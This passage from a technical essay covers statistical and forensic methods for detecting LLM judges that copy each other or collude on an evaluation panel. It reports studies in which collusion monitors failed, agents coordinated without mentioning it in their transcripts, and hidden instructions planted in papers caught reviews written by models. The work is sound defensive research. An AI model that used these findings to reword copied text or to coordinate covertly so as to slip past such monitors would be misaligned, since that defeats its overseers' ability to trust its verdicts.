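If the isolated run produces no matches above the threshold, the false-match rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability that n independent pairs all produce no matches is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The operator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* calls this the Rule of 3 and gives the example of 300 comparisons with no false matches, which support a bound of 1 percent. A bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 such comparisons.

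Five judges and 1,000 items give 10,000 same-item pairs, but those pairs aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than 10,000 independent pairs would. If an item is so easy that all five judges write "the answer is correct and complete", that item alone produces ten matches. And if Judge A's critique matches Judge B's, and Judge B's matches Judge C's, then Judge A's probably matches Judge C's. The biometric guide warns of the same problem with people, where ten pairs of samples from each of a hundred people give less information than one pair from each of a thousand.

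The cautious solution is to count items instead of pairs of critiques. A clean run on 1,000 items then supports a bound of 0.3 percent, instead of the 0.03 percent obtained by counting pairs. The 0.3 percent bound also applies to any single pair of judges, because 1,000 items yield only 1,000 pairs of critiques from them. A bound of 0.1 percent for every pair of judges takes about 3,000 items. Running each judge ten times on the original 1,000 items gives many more comparisons but no information about other items. Even 3,000 items may be too few if they include fifty versions of the savings question.

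If the baseline contains matches, the operator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling. The software draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws an item, it includes all ten comparisons for that item, which keeps related pairs together. It then calculates the false-match rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the uncertainty range.

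Resampling doesn't work for very rare errors. If the baseline contains no matches, neither does any resample, so the range runs from zero to zero. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) tested several methods on simulated data and photographs of faces, where the same picture also takes part in many comparisons. When errors were rare, resampling and formulas that treated every comparison as independent often gave ranges that were much too narrow. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that still gives a reasonable range near zero, with the sample size reduced to allow for the dependence between comparisons.

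For comparisons within one person, which correspond to same-item pairs, the reduced sample size can fall as low as the number of people. For the panel, it is between 1,000 and 10,000. If the isolated run produced 20 matches, the estimated rate would be 0.2 percent either way. The 95 percent interval would be 0.13 to 0.31 percent if all 10,000 pairs were independent, but 0.05 to 0.73 percent if they were equivalent to only 1,000 independent pairs. The extra comparisons are still useful, because the true sample size usually lies between those extremes.

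### What one match is worth

The false-match rate is the chance that an honest pair of critiques gets flagged. But the operator wants to know the chance that a flagged pair is a copy, which also depends on what share of copies the search detects and how common copying is.

In an illustrative case, five judges grade 1,000 items, and 10 of the 10,000 same-item pairs involve copying. The search detects 90 percent of copies and has a false-match rate of 0.2 percent, so it flags 9 copied pairs and about 20 honest ones. A flagged pair therefore has only about a 31 percent chance of being a copy, despite the low false-match rate.

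The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the match separately from the rarity of copying. It is the probability of a match if copying took place divided by the probability of a match if it didn't, which here is 0.9/0.002, or 450. Multiplying the odds of copying before the match by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The odds start at 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999, and the ratio raises them to 450 to 999, which is again a probability of 31 percent. The match is strong evidence of copying, but copying was so unlikely to begin with that an innocent explanation is still more likely.

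Now suppose all five judges run on one model at a low temperature, and honest critiques match 30 percent of the time. The search still flags 9 copies, but also about 3,000 honest pairs. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.3, or 3, so a match raises the chance that a pair is a copy from 0.1 percent to about 0.3 percent, and the operator learns very little. A higher threshold might help if the honest matches are merely similar. If they are identical word for word, no threshold can separate them from copies.

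A match is uninformative if its likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning it is about as likely without copying as with it. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) cites an extreme case from programming courses, an analysis by Hicks and colleagues in which MOSS flagged 93 percent of submissions for some solutions of about ten lines. There was no evidence of cheating, and the submissions matched because there was only one sensible way to write the program. Even if MOSS had caught every real copy, the likelihood ratio of a flag would have been only 1/0.93, or about 1.08. A match between one-sentence critiques of an answer with one obvious mistake could easily be just as uninformative.

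Longer texts leave more room for differences. Dickey reviewed the code of about a hundred students a semester for four years, and reports that even pairs who regularly solved problems together wrote very different programs unless they had looked at each other's code. This did not hold for short answers.

The 90 percent detection rate also needs measuring. Romero and colleagues took their innocent pairs of pupils, replaced some of one pupil's answers with the other's, and counted how many of the altered pairs each test caught. An operator can do the same by planting copies among the isolated critiques. Metales and colleagues did this with 200 news articles, removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30 percent of each. Their detector linked 92 percent of the shortened copies to the originals. Such a rate applies only to the kind of editing the operator planted, and a judge that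 rewords what it copies would be much harder to catch.

Nobody has measured how often LLM judges copy one another, so the base rate of 10 pairs in 10,000 is the least certain number in the example, and it has a large effect on the result.

| Copied pairs among 10,000 (illustrative) | True flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged pair is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
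| 100 | 90 | 20 | 82% |

In principle, the operator could estimate the base rate of copying from the total number of flags. With no copying, the search should produce about 20, so an operator who sees 29 might estimate nine copies. But chance alone would produce 29 or more about 3 percent of the time, even if the matches were independent. And if the true false-match rate were 0.31 percent instead of 0.2, honest pairs would produce about 31 flags. A modest excess therefore can't establish that any judge copied. The operator may do better to set the starting probability from what is known about the system, making it higher for judges that can read a shared folder than for judges on separate machines.

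### When the same two judges keep matching

A single match may be a coincidence, but ten between the same two judges seem much harder to explain that way. Day relied on this argument for the large cluster of referee accounts in *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud*.

Romero and colleagues give the argument a mathematical basis. Two pupils who work separately have some probability of choosing the same answer to each exam question. If these probabilities are known and the questions are independent, the likelihood ratio for copying rises with the number of matching answers. Flagging a pair when that number exceeds a cutoff therefore catches at least as much copying as any other test with the same rate of false accusations. The same method can be applied to LLM judges by treating the items they critique as exam questions and matching critiques as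 matching answers.

In the illustrative panel, two unrelated judges match by coincidence on an average of 2 out of 1,000 items. If these matches arise independently, the probability of 10 or more is about one in 20,000. The panel contains ten pairs of judges, so the chance that at least one pair has that many coincidental matches is about one in 2,000.

Smaller counts need more care. An honest pair of judges reaches six matches only 1.7 percent of the time, but among ten such pairs, there is a roughly 15 percent chance that at least one will. Romero and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of accusations that are false. With ten pairs and a limit of 5 percent, a lone suspicious pair would need a count that honest judges reach at most 0.5 percent of the time, which is seven matches in this example.

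Easy items don't undermine the calculation by themselves. Suppose all the coincidences come from 20 easy items, and the two judges have a 10 percent chance of matching on each. The average is still two matches, and ten or more become even less likely, at about seven in a million.

The danger is that the two judges share something that makes false matches more likely on every item. If both use a template with a sentence that the cleaning missed, their false-match rate might be 1 percent instead of 0.2 percent. They would then average ten matches over 1,000 items, and would have ten or more 54 percent of the time. If they run on the same model and match on 30 percent of items, they would average 300 matches, and ten would be surprisingly few.

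Ten matches can therefore be overwhelming evidence of copying or almost none, depending on how many matches the judges would produce without it. Suppose the alternative is that one judge copied the other on ten items. The search would probably detect nine of these and add a few coincidental matches. For unrelated judges, a count of ten or more is about 18,000 times as probable with this copying as without it. For the judges with the leftover template sentence, it is only 1.8 times as probable. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of ten separate matches would give an enormous number, but this is valid only if the innocent causes of those matches are independent, and a shared model or template is a single cause that can produce many matches.

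This is the main reason to keep a separate baseline for each pair of judges. If two judges also match on about ten items when they run separately, the panel's ten matches need no further explanation. If they match on only two, the difference is some evidence of copying or coordination, but weaker evidence than the one-in-20,000 figure suggests, because the 0.2 percent rate is estimated from only two matches. Suppose each run covers 1,000 items and the true match rate is the same in both. If there are twelve matches in total, ten or more will fall in the panel's run about 2 percent of the time. The operator would need a much larger baseline to claim odds of thousands to one.

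### Letting the costs set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more copies but also flags more honest pairs. The table shows three thresholds for the same panel, with 10 copied pairs among 10,000. The detection and false-match rates are again invented.

| Threshold (illustrative) | Copies detected | False-match rate | True flags | False flags | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged pair is a copy |
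|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 2% | 9.7 | 200 | 49 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 450 | 31% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 5,000 | 83% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one finds 0.7 more copies on average and adds 180 false flags. If a flag only means that someone reads two critiques side by side, the change is worthwhile when missing a copy is worse than about 260 unnecessary readings. That could be the case in a small audit where each verdict affects somebody's job, but it is unlikely to be in a routine benchmark.

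Raising the threshold from the middle to the high position misses four more copies but avoids 19 false flags. The high threshold is better if a false flag does more than about a fifth as much harm as a missed copy. It probably does if the system discards a judge's vote automatically, and almost certainly does if the operator plans to accuse a supplier of cheating. But the high threshold is harder to justify from data, because showing that the false-match rate is no more than 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 independent pairs without a match.

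The operator can also set a minimum likelihood ratio for each action, based on the harm or effort involved. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed copy, accusing someone makes sense only when the chance of copying exceeds 90 percent. With starting odds of 1 to 999, that requires a ratio of about 9,000. If reading a pair is a twentieth as bad as missing a copy, a ratio of about 50 is enough to justify reading it. A ratio of 450 therefore justifies a closer look but not an accusation, and the same-model ratio of 3 justifies neither.

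Reporting the score with each flag helps someone with limited time read the highest-scoring pairs first. The middle threshold flags 29 pairs. Six of these also exceed the high threshold, and five of the six are copies, compared with only four of the other 23.

According to Romero and colleagues, if such tests cast suspicion on more than 60 percent of the pupils in a room, the agency that ran the Colombian exams makes everyone in the room retake the exam under stricter supervision. It doesn't use the tests to accuse individual pupils. Judges on a panel can likewise grade the item again in isolation. This takes only a few model calls and doesn't require accusing any judge, so even fairly weak evidence can justify it.

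## Reworded copies and coordination without shared text

Suppose Judge B had read Judge A's critique of the savings answer and then written, "The method is right, but it adds interest once a year rather than every month, which leaves the total a little short." The two critiques make the same point but share no two consecutive words, so their Jaccard similarity is zero and a shingle search can't find the copy. Someone who noticed that the critiques make the same point still couldn't be sure that Judge B had copied, because a judge that had never seen Judge A's critique could have written the same sentence.

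Nobody has measured how many reworded copies a text-overlap search misses among critiques. The closest test is a study of duplicated news articles by Metales and colleagues, which used the same method.

### How the method scored on news

Metales and colleagues randomly sampled 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets. Their software compared the first 2,000 characters of each, using five-word shingles, MinHash fingerprints of 64 values and a Jaccard threshold of 0.6. It linked 18.9 percent of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the full collection and left out many articles' copies.

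In the labelled sample, 82 percent of the linked pairs were correct, or 97 percent once the software ignored recurring lines. The most common causes were a shared news agency story (52 of the 150 pairs) and newspapers with the same owner (40). An AI assistant that could see the similarity scores drafted these labels, which might have biased them. But when two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts or the scores, they always agreed with each other on whether a pair had a common source and rarely disagreed with the assistant.

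Most of the search's matches were therefore correct. To see what it missed, the researchers tested it on their 200 shortened reprints and on rewrites of the same articles by three language models. They told the models to change the wording but keep every fact, name and number.

| Type of copy | Linked to the original | Median Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly edited reprint | 92% | 0.81 |
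| Rewrite by phi4 | 0 of 200 | 0.04 |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 0 of 200 | 0.06 |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 200 | 0.06 |

A slightly lower threshold would not have helped, since the typical rewrite scored about 0.06 and the threshold was 0.6. The search found none of the 200 rewrites, so by the rule of three, it would find at most about 1.5 percent of such rewrites, with 95 percent confidence.

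The 92 percent for edited reprints is probably too high for critiques. The articles in that test had at least 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, and the same edit lowers the score much more in a short text. Judge B's original critique differs from Judge A's by one word but scores 0.47, so this search would have missed it.

### Rewording can make repetition more convincing

To test whether LLM judges treat copies as confirmation, the researchers varied both the number and the wording of the reports. The table covers 80 false claims about invented people. When shown no reports, no judge accepted more than 1 percent of these claims.

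| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports and a note that they have one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could add little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increase from 64 to 76 percent could be due to chance, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. It seems to have treated identical wording as a reason for doubt.

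Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the only model that reliably heeded the note about a single source, though it did so less when the reports were reworded. When a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, the model still accepted 36 percent of the false claims. With the note on identical reports, it accepted none of the true claims about invented people either, so it apparently treated the note as a general warning rather than counting sources.

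On a panel, reworded copies could therefore be both the hardest to find and the most persuasive. The effect may be smaller than in the experiment, because a model that combines critiques can usually read the graded answer and check the criticism itself. The judges in the experiment couldn't check the facts they were given, which were about fictional people.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

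Embeddings compare meaning, so they can match reworded text to its original, but they also give high similarity scores to independent texts on the same subject. Metales and colleagues found that rewrites had a median cosine similarity to the original of 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the embedding model. Independent reports of the same event scored 0.84 to 0.94. A threshold for detecting rewrites has to fit in the small gap between the two.

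Critiques of the same item have the same problem, since answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers express the same idea. Embeddings should work better on cross-item pairs, because there is no shared subject to raise the score. For example, an embedding search would probably find a reworded version of the compound-interest complaint in a critique of a history answer.

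### Matching individual criticisms

Another approach compares the points that the critiques make, as Gusev did with peer reviews. A majority of three other models agreed with 83.6 percent of the matches this method found, and the method found 78.4 percent of the matches that the majority identified. Rewriting the reviews hardly changed the measured overlap, so this method can detect copies that share no wording.

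It also matches criticisms that two judges reached separately. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, separate AI reviewers made the same criticism in about a fifth of the pairs compared. The savings answer has only one mistake, so any competent judge should report it. A matching criticism is then about as likely without copying as with it, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

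The matching also introduces errors. On 164 pairs of criticisms labelled by people, the language model used for matching in that study correctly identified 87.1 percent of true matches and 96.8 percent of non-matches, so it wrongly matched 3.2 percent of the pairs that differed. If only 3.4 percent of pairs truly match, as among the human reviewers, about half of the matches it reports will be wrong. At the AI reviewers' rate of 20.9 percent, about one in eight will be wrong. The researchers corrected their overall rates for these errors, but an operator can't correct an individual match in the same way.

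### Comparing names and figures

Metales and colleagues tried a third approach, based on the idea that a rewrite keeps most of the original's names and numbers, while a second reporter usually adds new ones. Their software extracts the named entities (people, places, organisations, dates, amounts and so on) and the quotations from both reports. The novelty of the later report is the share of its items that don't appear in the earlier one:

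novelty = items found only in the later report / all items in the later report

If the later report has ten items and two of them are new, its novelty is 0.2. The software flags anything below 0.4 as a copy. The researchers fixed that threshold before running the test.

This test caught 91 percent of the rewrites by phi4, 90 percent by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81 percent by Llama 3.2. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had independently labelled as separate reports of the same event. However, the instruction to keep every name and number made the rewrites unusually easy for this test to catch.

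The researchers also tested 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, such as an agency story or a press release. The test detected only 17 percent of these natural derivatives, because the journalists had usually added names and figures of their own.

The table compares the approaches by AUC, which is the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen copy as more copy-like than a randomly chosen independent report. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1. TF-IDF compares how often words occur in two texts, with more weight on rare words.

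| AUC against 100 independent pairs | Rewrites by phi4 | Natural derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word shingles (Jaccard) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings and other neural models | 0.66–0.97 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Names, with or without quotations | 0.98–0.99 | 0.61–0.63 |

TF-IDF, a much older and simpler method, did as well on rewrites as the best embedding model. On natural derivatives, ordinary shingles did best, because some journalists had kept long passages from the source. All of these pairs had a Jaccard similarity below 0.2, so a threshold of 0.6 would have missed every one. But low scores can be informative if independent texts score even lower. If two judges hardly ever exceed 0.05 when they work separately, a score of 0.15 is worth investigating.

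It's unclear which column is the better guide to LLM judges. A judge told to rephrase another's critique would produce something like the phi4 rewrites, but one that read the other critique, examined the answer for itself and then wrote its own critique would be closer to the journalists. Comparing names would probably miss the connection in that second case.

Names and figures are also less useful in critiques than in news, because most of them come from the graded item. Every honest critique of the savings answer is likely to mention 1,000 euros, 5 percent and ten years, so its novelty will be low even if the judge worked alone. The operator could ignore names and figures that appear in the item, but a short critique might then have none left, and the study's software automatically flags a text with nothing to extract. The test also can't distinguish agreement from contradiction, since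 critiques that call the result "18 euros too low" and "18 euros too high" contain the same figure.

### Removing copies does not remove collusion

Metales and colleagues then tested whether finding copies protects a judge. They inserted true and false claims into real articles, grouped the articles that the shingle search and name comparison together flagged as copies, and showed the judge one report from each group. The table gives the results for phi4.

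| How the false claim spread | Accepted with all reports shown | Accepted with one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| Two colluding sources that did not copy each other | 62% | 61% |

With the shingle search alone, phi4 still accepted 67 percent of the reworded claims. The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same search to choose the reprinted articles, but this doesn't affect the other two rows. The drop in accepted true claims was modest for phi4, at 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 showed a similar pattern, but its drop was 10 points, presumably because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims.

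Grouping did not affect collusion because the two sources had not copied each other. Two judges on a panel would present the same problem if they agreed to favour one company's model but wrote their own critiques.

### How well collusion monitors work

Mohsin and Rahman tested other detectors on discussions in AI committees, where there may be no copied text. They used 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 innocent discussions, and tested the detectors both before and after the committee voted.

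| Detector | After the vote | Before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that checks for votes for the colluders' option | AUC 0.990 | Detects nothing |
| Two LLM judges reading the discussion | AUC 0.97 each | AUC 0.67 each |
| Word-frequency classifier (TF-IDF) | Not given | AUC 0.68; catches 20% at a 1% false-alarm rate |

The strong results after the vote are weak evidence of how the rule would perform on real panels. The rule worked because the researchers knew which option the colluders wanted and honest committees seldom chose it. An operator usually doesn't know which answer a colluding judge would favour, and honest judges may well prefer the same one. In a second task, where honest groups also sometimes chose the colluders' option, the rule had a 1 percent false-alarm rate but caught only 15 percent of attempts.

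The word-frequency classifier is the closest of these to a text-overlap search, but it learned from labelled examples of collusion, which an operator is unlikely to have. Catching 20 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If one discussion in a hundred involves collusion, a flagged discussion has about a 17 percent chance of being collusive, and an unflagged one has a 0.8 percent chance, only slightly below the 1 percent base rate.

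Text-based detection did better in a different set of discussions, where the agents had coordinated openly. A classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.89 there. Wording can therefore reveal collusion when agents mention it, but they may collude without doing so. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) reports one environment in which the coordination came up in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

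Their own detectors read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 in a task where transcripts revealed little. Mohsin and Rahman trained a detector the same way, but it caught only 6 percent of attempts before the vote. An improved version caught 86 percent, mostly by detecting that an agent had received a secret instruction. When they removed the instruction from the input, the detector's AUC for distinguishing colluders from agents that had refused to collude fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Such detectors also need access to the model's internals, which an operator doesn't have for judges that run on another company's servers.

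Records of behaviour also have limits. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) added simulated groups of colluding reviewers to records of who had asked to review which papers. For one kind of ten-member group, the best algorithm's list of suspects had an average Jaccard similarity of only 31 percent with the true members. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compared what AI agents said with what they did and concluded that neither was enough to identify every kind of collusion. Some agents planned to collude but often didn't act on the plan, so even a message explicitly planning collusion doesn't prove that a verdict changed.

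### What a clean search rules out

If a search finds no match, verbatim copying and light editing become unlikely, but rewording and coordination remain about as likely as before. Suppose an operator has reason to suspect a pair of critiques and thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the judges worked separately. The search detects 92 percent of lightly edited copies and flags 0.2 percent of other pairs. The starting probabilities in the table are invented.

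| Explanation | Before the search | Chance of no match | After a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim or lightly edited copy | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Reworded copy | 20% | 99.8% | 24.5% |
| Coordination without shared text | 20% | 99.8% | 24.5% |
| Separate work | 40% | 99.8% | 49% |

The search has nearly eliminated the first explanation, but the chance that the judges did not work separately has only fallen from 60 to 51 percent. Reporting that the search "found no evidence of collusion" would be accurate but misleading. It would be better to report that the search found no verbatim or lightly edited copying, and to give the detection rate for planted copies of similar length.

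Even that narrower conclusion depends on how the operator searched. A search with a Jaccard threshold of 0.6 and no containment check would miss Judge C's critique, even though it repeats all of Judge A's. The result also covers only the texts in the collection. If two judges copied different parts of a third critique that the system didn't keep, their critiques might not match each other.

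## Tracing the cause of a match

When a search flags a pair of critiques, the operator still has to find out why they match. In many cases, the operator can do this in a few minutes by checking the evaluation software's records. If the records don't show the cause, the operator can pay for more model calls, either to run the judges again or to give each judge a slightly different input and see where the differences appear.

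### What the records show

Model providers usually give each request its own identifier, and OpenAI's *API Overview* lists request IDs among the features its services share. If two critiques have the same identifier, the program saved one output twice. If the identifiers differ, the critiques came from separate calls, unless the program attached the wrong text to one of them. Comparing the saved critiques with the provider's raw replies will reveal that mistake.

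The second request may also never have reached a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Caching* explains how this can happen in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. With caching on, Inspect returns a stored reply if a new request has the same model name, service address, prompt, settings, tools and epoch number as an earlier one (an epoch is one pass through the items). It keeps replies for a week by default. Two judges can receive the same stored reply only if they have the same model name and prompt. When they do receive the same reply, their critiques will be identical however high the temperature.

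Other tools also cache replies. In an example from the Ragas documentation, a repeated request returns the same output 60 times faster and at no cost, so an unusually quick reply is a clue that it was cached, even if the log doesn't mention the cache. Evalite also caches calls to judges, and its documentation recommends turning the cache off for final runs. An operator who forgets could easily get duplicates.

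Providers also cache prompts to avoid reprocessing them, but these caches don't reuse the reply. Judges that share a long rubric will often show cache reads in their token counts, and these reads are not evidence of a duplicated critique.

According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, Inspect's log of each model call includes the model, all the input messages, the settings, the number of retries, any use of Inspect's cache, and the start and completion times. The input messages matter most, because if Judge C's contain Judge A's critique, Judge C could have copied it. The times can rule out copying if Judge C's call ended before Judge A's began.

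A judge that can use tools may find another critique without receiving it in a message. Inspect also logs the commands a judge runs and the files it opens, but it cuts the recorded output to 100 lines. A critique further down a long file would be missing from the log even though the judge could have read it.

### Whether two names are two models

The model name in the log may not identify the model. UK AISI points out that many names are aliases whose underlying version can change, so two names that refer to the same model this month may refer to different models next month.

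Some services don't run the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of model access whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of these services by asking chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed the test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers.

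An operator who buys several judges from one such service could unknowingly get one cheap model under several names. The study covered only three popular resellers and doesn't show that this happens with official providers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a match with another model suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and that a service that passes the test may later switch models.

The operator can test directly whether two judges behave like one model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the question as a comparison of two samples, one from a service and one from a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the test needs only the texts, so it works on models whose internals are hidden. The same calculation can compare two judges. The operator collects many critiques from each on the same prompts and computes

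D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

A simple measure of similarity is the share of positions at which two texts have the same character. If it averages 0.3 both within each judge and between the two, D is 0, as expected if one model wrote all the critiques. If the average between judges is only 0.2, D is 0.2. To check whether such a value could be noise, the operator can shuffle the critiques between the two judges many times and recompute D each time.

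Both judges need the same prompt and settings, or one model run at two temperatures will look like two models. A value of D near zero proves little if the samples are small. A dishonest provider can also defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test questions or mix replies from the real model with those from a substitute. Using ordinary grading items as test prompts makes them harder to recognise.

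### Running the judges again

If the records don't show what caused the match, the operator can run both judges again on the same item in separate sessions. The cache has to be off, or the software may return the stored critiques and the match will seem to recur. The temperature and model version should stay the same, because a higher temperature alone could remove the match.

A match that recurs points to a common model, a common prompt or a shared prior, even when it looks very odd to a human reader. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models from four developers write 20,000 stories from prompts such as "Write a story." Just over half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 26.5 percent included the name Elias, which was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. At that rate, two stories written separately would both mention a lighthouse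 about a quarter of the time.

The cause was hard to find even with access to training data. One of the four models, OLMo, has public training data, and only 3.9 percent of the stories in the later stages of its training contained any of the 11 most typical words, compared with 88.3 percent of the generated stories. An operator therefore can't infer how rare a phrase is for a judge from its rarity in human writing, or even in training data, but can measure it directly by rerunning the judge. These percentages don't carry over to critiques, because the story prompts left almost everything open.

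If the match disappears, one judge may have seen the other's text in the original run, or the match may have been a coincidence. A single rerun can't separate these explanations, because a coincidence would usually disappear too. If the judges run 20 more times and never match, their match rate on this item is probably below 15 percent, by the rule of three. If copying would produce a match 90 percent of the time, the original match then has a likelihood ratio of at least 6 in favor of copying over coincidence. With 300 reruns and no match, the upper limit falls to 1 percent and the ratio rises to at least 90.

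These reruns measure how often the judges' critiques match on the flagged item, which may be far easier than the average item in the baseline. They don't correct for the number of pairs searched, so in a large panel the match could still be a rare coincidence.

A comparison with reruns in the original setup, including any shared folder or conversation history, is more informative. Suppose the judges match in all five reruns with the shared folder and in none of five without it. If the folder made no difference, all five matches would fall in the shared-folder reruns only once in 252 times. If the judges match in neither setup, the original match was probably a coincidence or a temporary fault.

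### Giving each judge its own label

The operator can also put a different harmless detail in each judge's input, such as a random item label. Judge A might receive the savings answer as "item 417" and Judge C as "item 052", with instructions to refer to the answer by its label. If "item 417" then appears in Judge C's critique, the text probably came from Judge A.

A shared model, rubric or item can make critiques similar, but none of these affects which label the operator draws for Judge A. With 1,000 equally likely labels, Judge C has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming Judge A's label by luck, regardless of its training or tendencies. Unlike containment, the label also shows which judge copied the other.

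Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, used the same reasoning to catch referees who hand their work to a language model. In each paper they hid an instruction for the model to open its review with a specific phrase, which they drew at random from a list of 1,200. One phrase on the list is "This paper addresses the problem". If every paper used that phrase, a human referee who always starts that way would be falsely flagged every time. Because the phrase is random, that referee has at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of a false match on each paper.

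In 12,000 reviews, that could still produce ten false matches. An operator whose panel grades many items can use six-digit labels, which reduce the chance of a false match to one in a million.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used marked papers on a large scale in 2026. Its organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review (*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. The organisers acted only against referees who had agreed not to use language models, and a person checked every flagged review in case the referee had merely mentioned the hidden instruction.

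The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 referees. ICML required authors to supply a referee in return for submitting, and it rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because their referees had broken the rule. The organisers estimated the probability of even one false flag among all the reviews they tested at 0.0001.

The true number of violations was probably higher. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time in tests, but referees could remove the phrases, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases. Baumann and colleagues think it is impossible to enforce a ban on language models in reviewing.

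ICML's marks could show that a referee had used a language model, but not that one referee had copied another, because all referees of a paper received the same two phrases. Tracing copying within a panel requires giving each judge a different mark, preferably a new one for each item.

Labels can survive rewording that defeats a shingle search. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, a made-up citation appeared in 98.6 percent of the reviews that models wrote from marked papers, and over 94 percent of marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them. An item label will probably survive less often, because a judge that knows its own label has a reason to replace a different one in copied text, and may do so without intending to hide the copying.

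The method also misses a judge that copies only the verdict, or a sentence without the label, and it can't detect coordination that leaves no shared text. It works only on new runs. A match doesn't prove that the judge did the copying, because a program that saves Judge A's critique under Judge C's name produces the same match.

Labels can also remove a match. Judges with different labels have different prompts, so Inspect's cache would no longer give them the same stored reply. If the duplicates stop once the judges have labels, the cache is a likely cause.

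### When two judges make the same mistake

Teachers have long treated identical mistakes as a sign of copying, and *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* calls it highly unlikely that independent referees would write the same sentence with the same error. But language models may make the same error without copying each other if they learned it from the same source.

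One example is the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to a scanning error that joined words from two columns of a 1950s article, and to a later translation error from Farsi. They gave models the beginnings of passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the term, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which come from different developers. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used in training. Two judges could therefore both use the term without either having seen the other's critique.

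Models share some kinds of falsehood more often than others. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) had six models write Rust programs and checked the packages, called crates, that the programs used. About 22 percent of the crate names were wrong. Some were real parts of Rust that the models had mistaken for crates, and 55 percent of these names came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of the other wrong names. These figures pool 2,794 tasks, so two models would give the same wrong name less often on any one task.

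Invented references recur across models much less often. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references and looked them up in three databases. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5 percent were confirmed as real, compared with 87.4 percent of those from two models and 95.6 percent of those from three or more. Some of the unconfirmed titles were probably real, since a web search found 8 of a sample of 75.

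Models may also agree on fictions without repeating the same name. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote a multiple-choice question about an invented concept and marked one answer as "correct". Other models, in fresh sessions, picked that answer more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing, especially if they came from the same family as the model that wrote the question.

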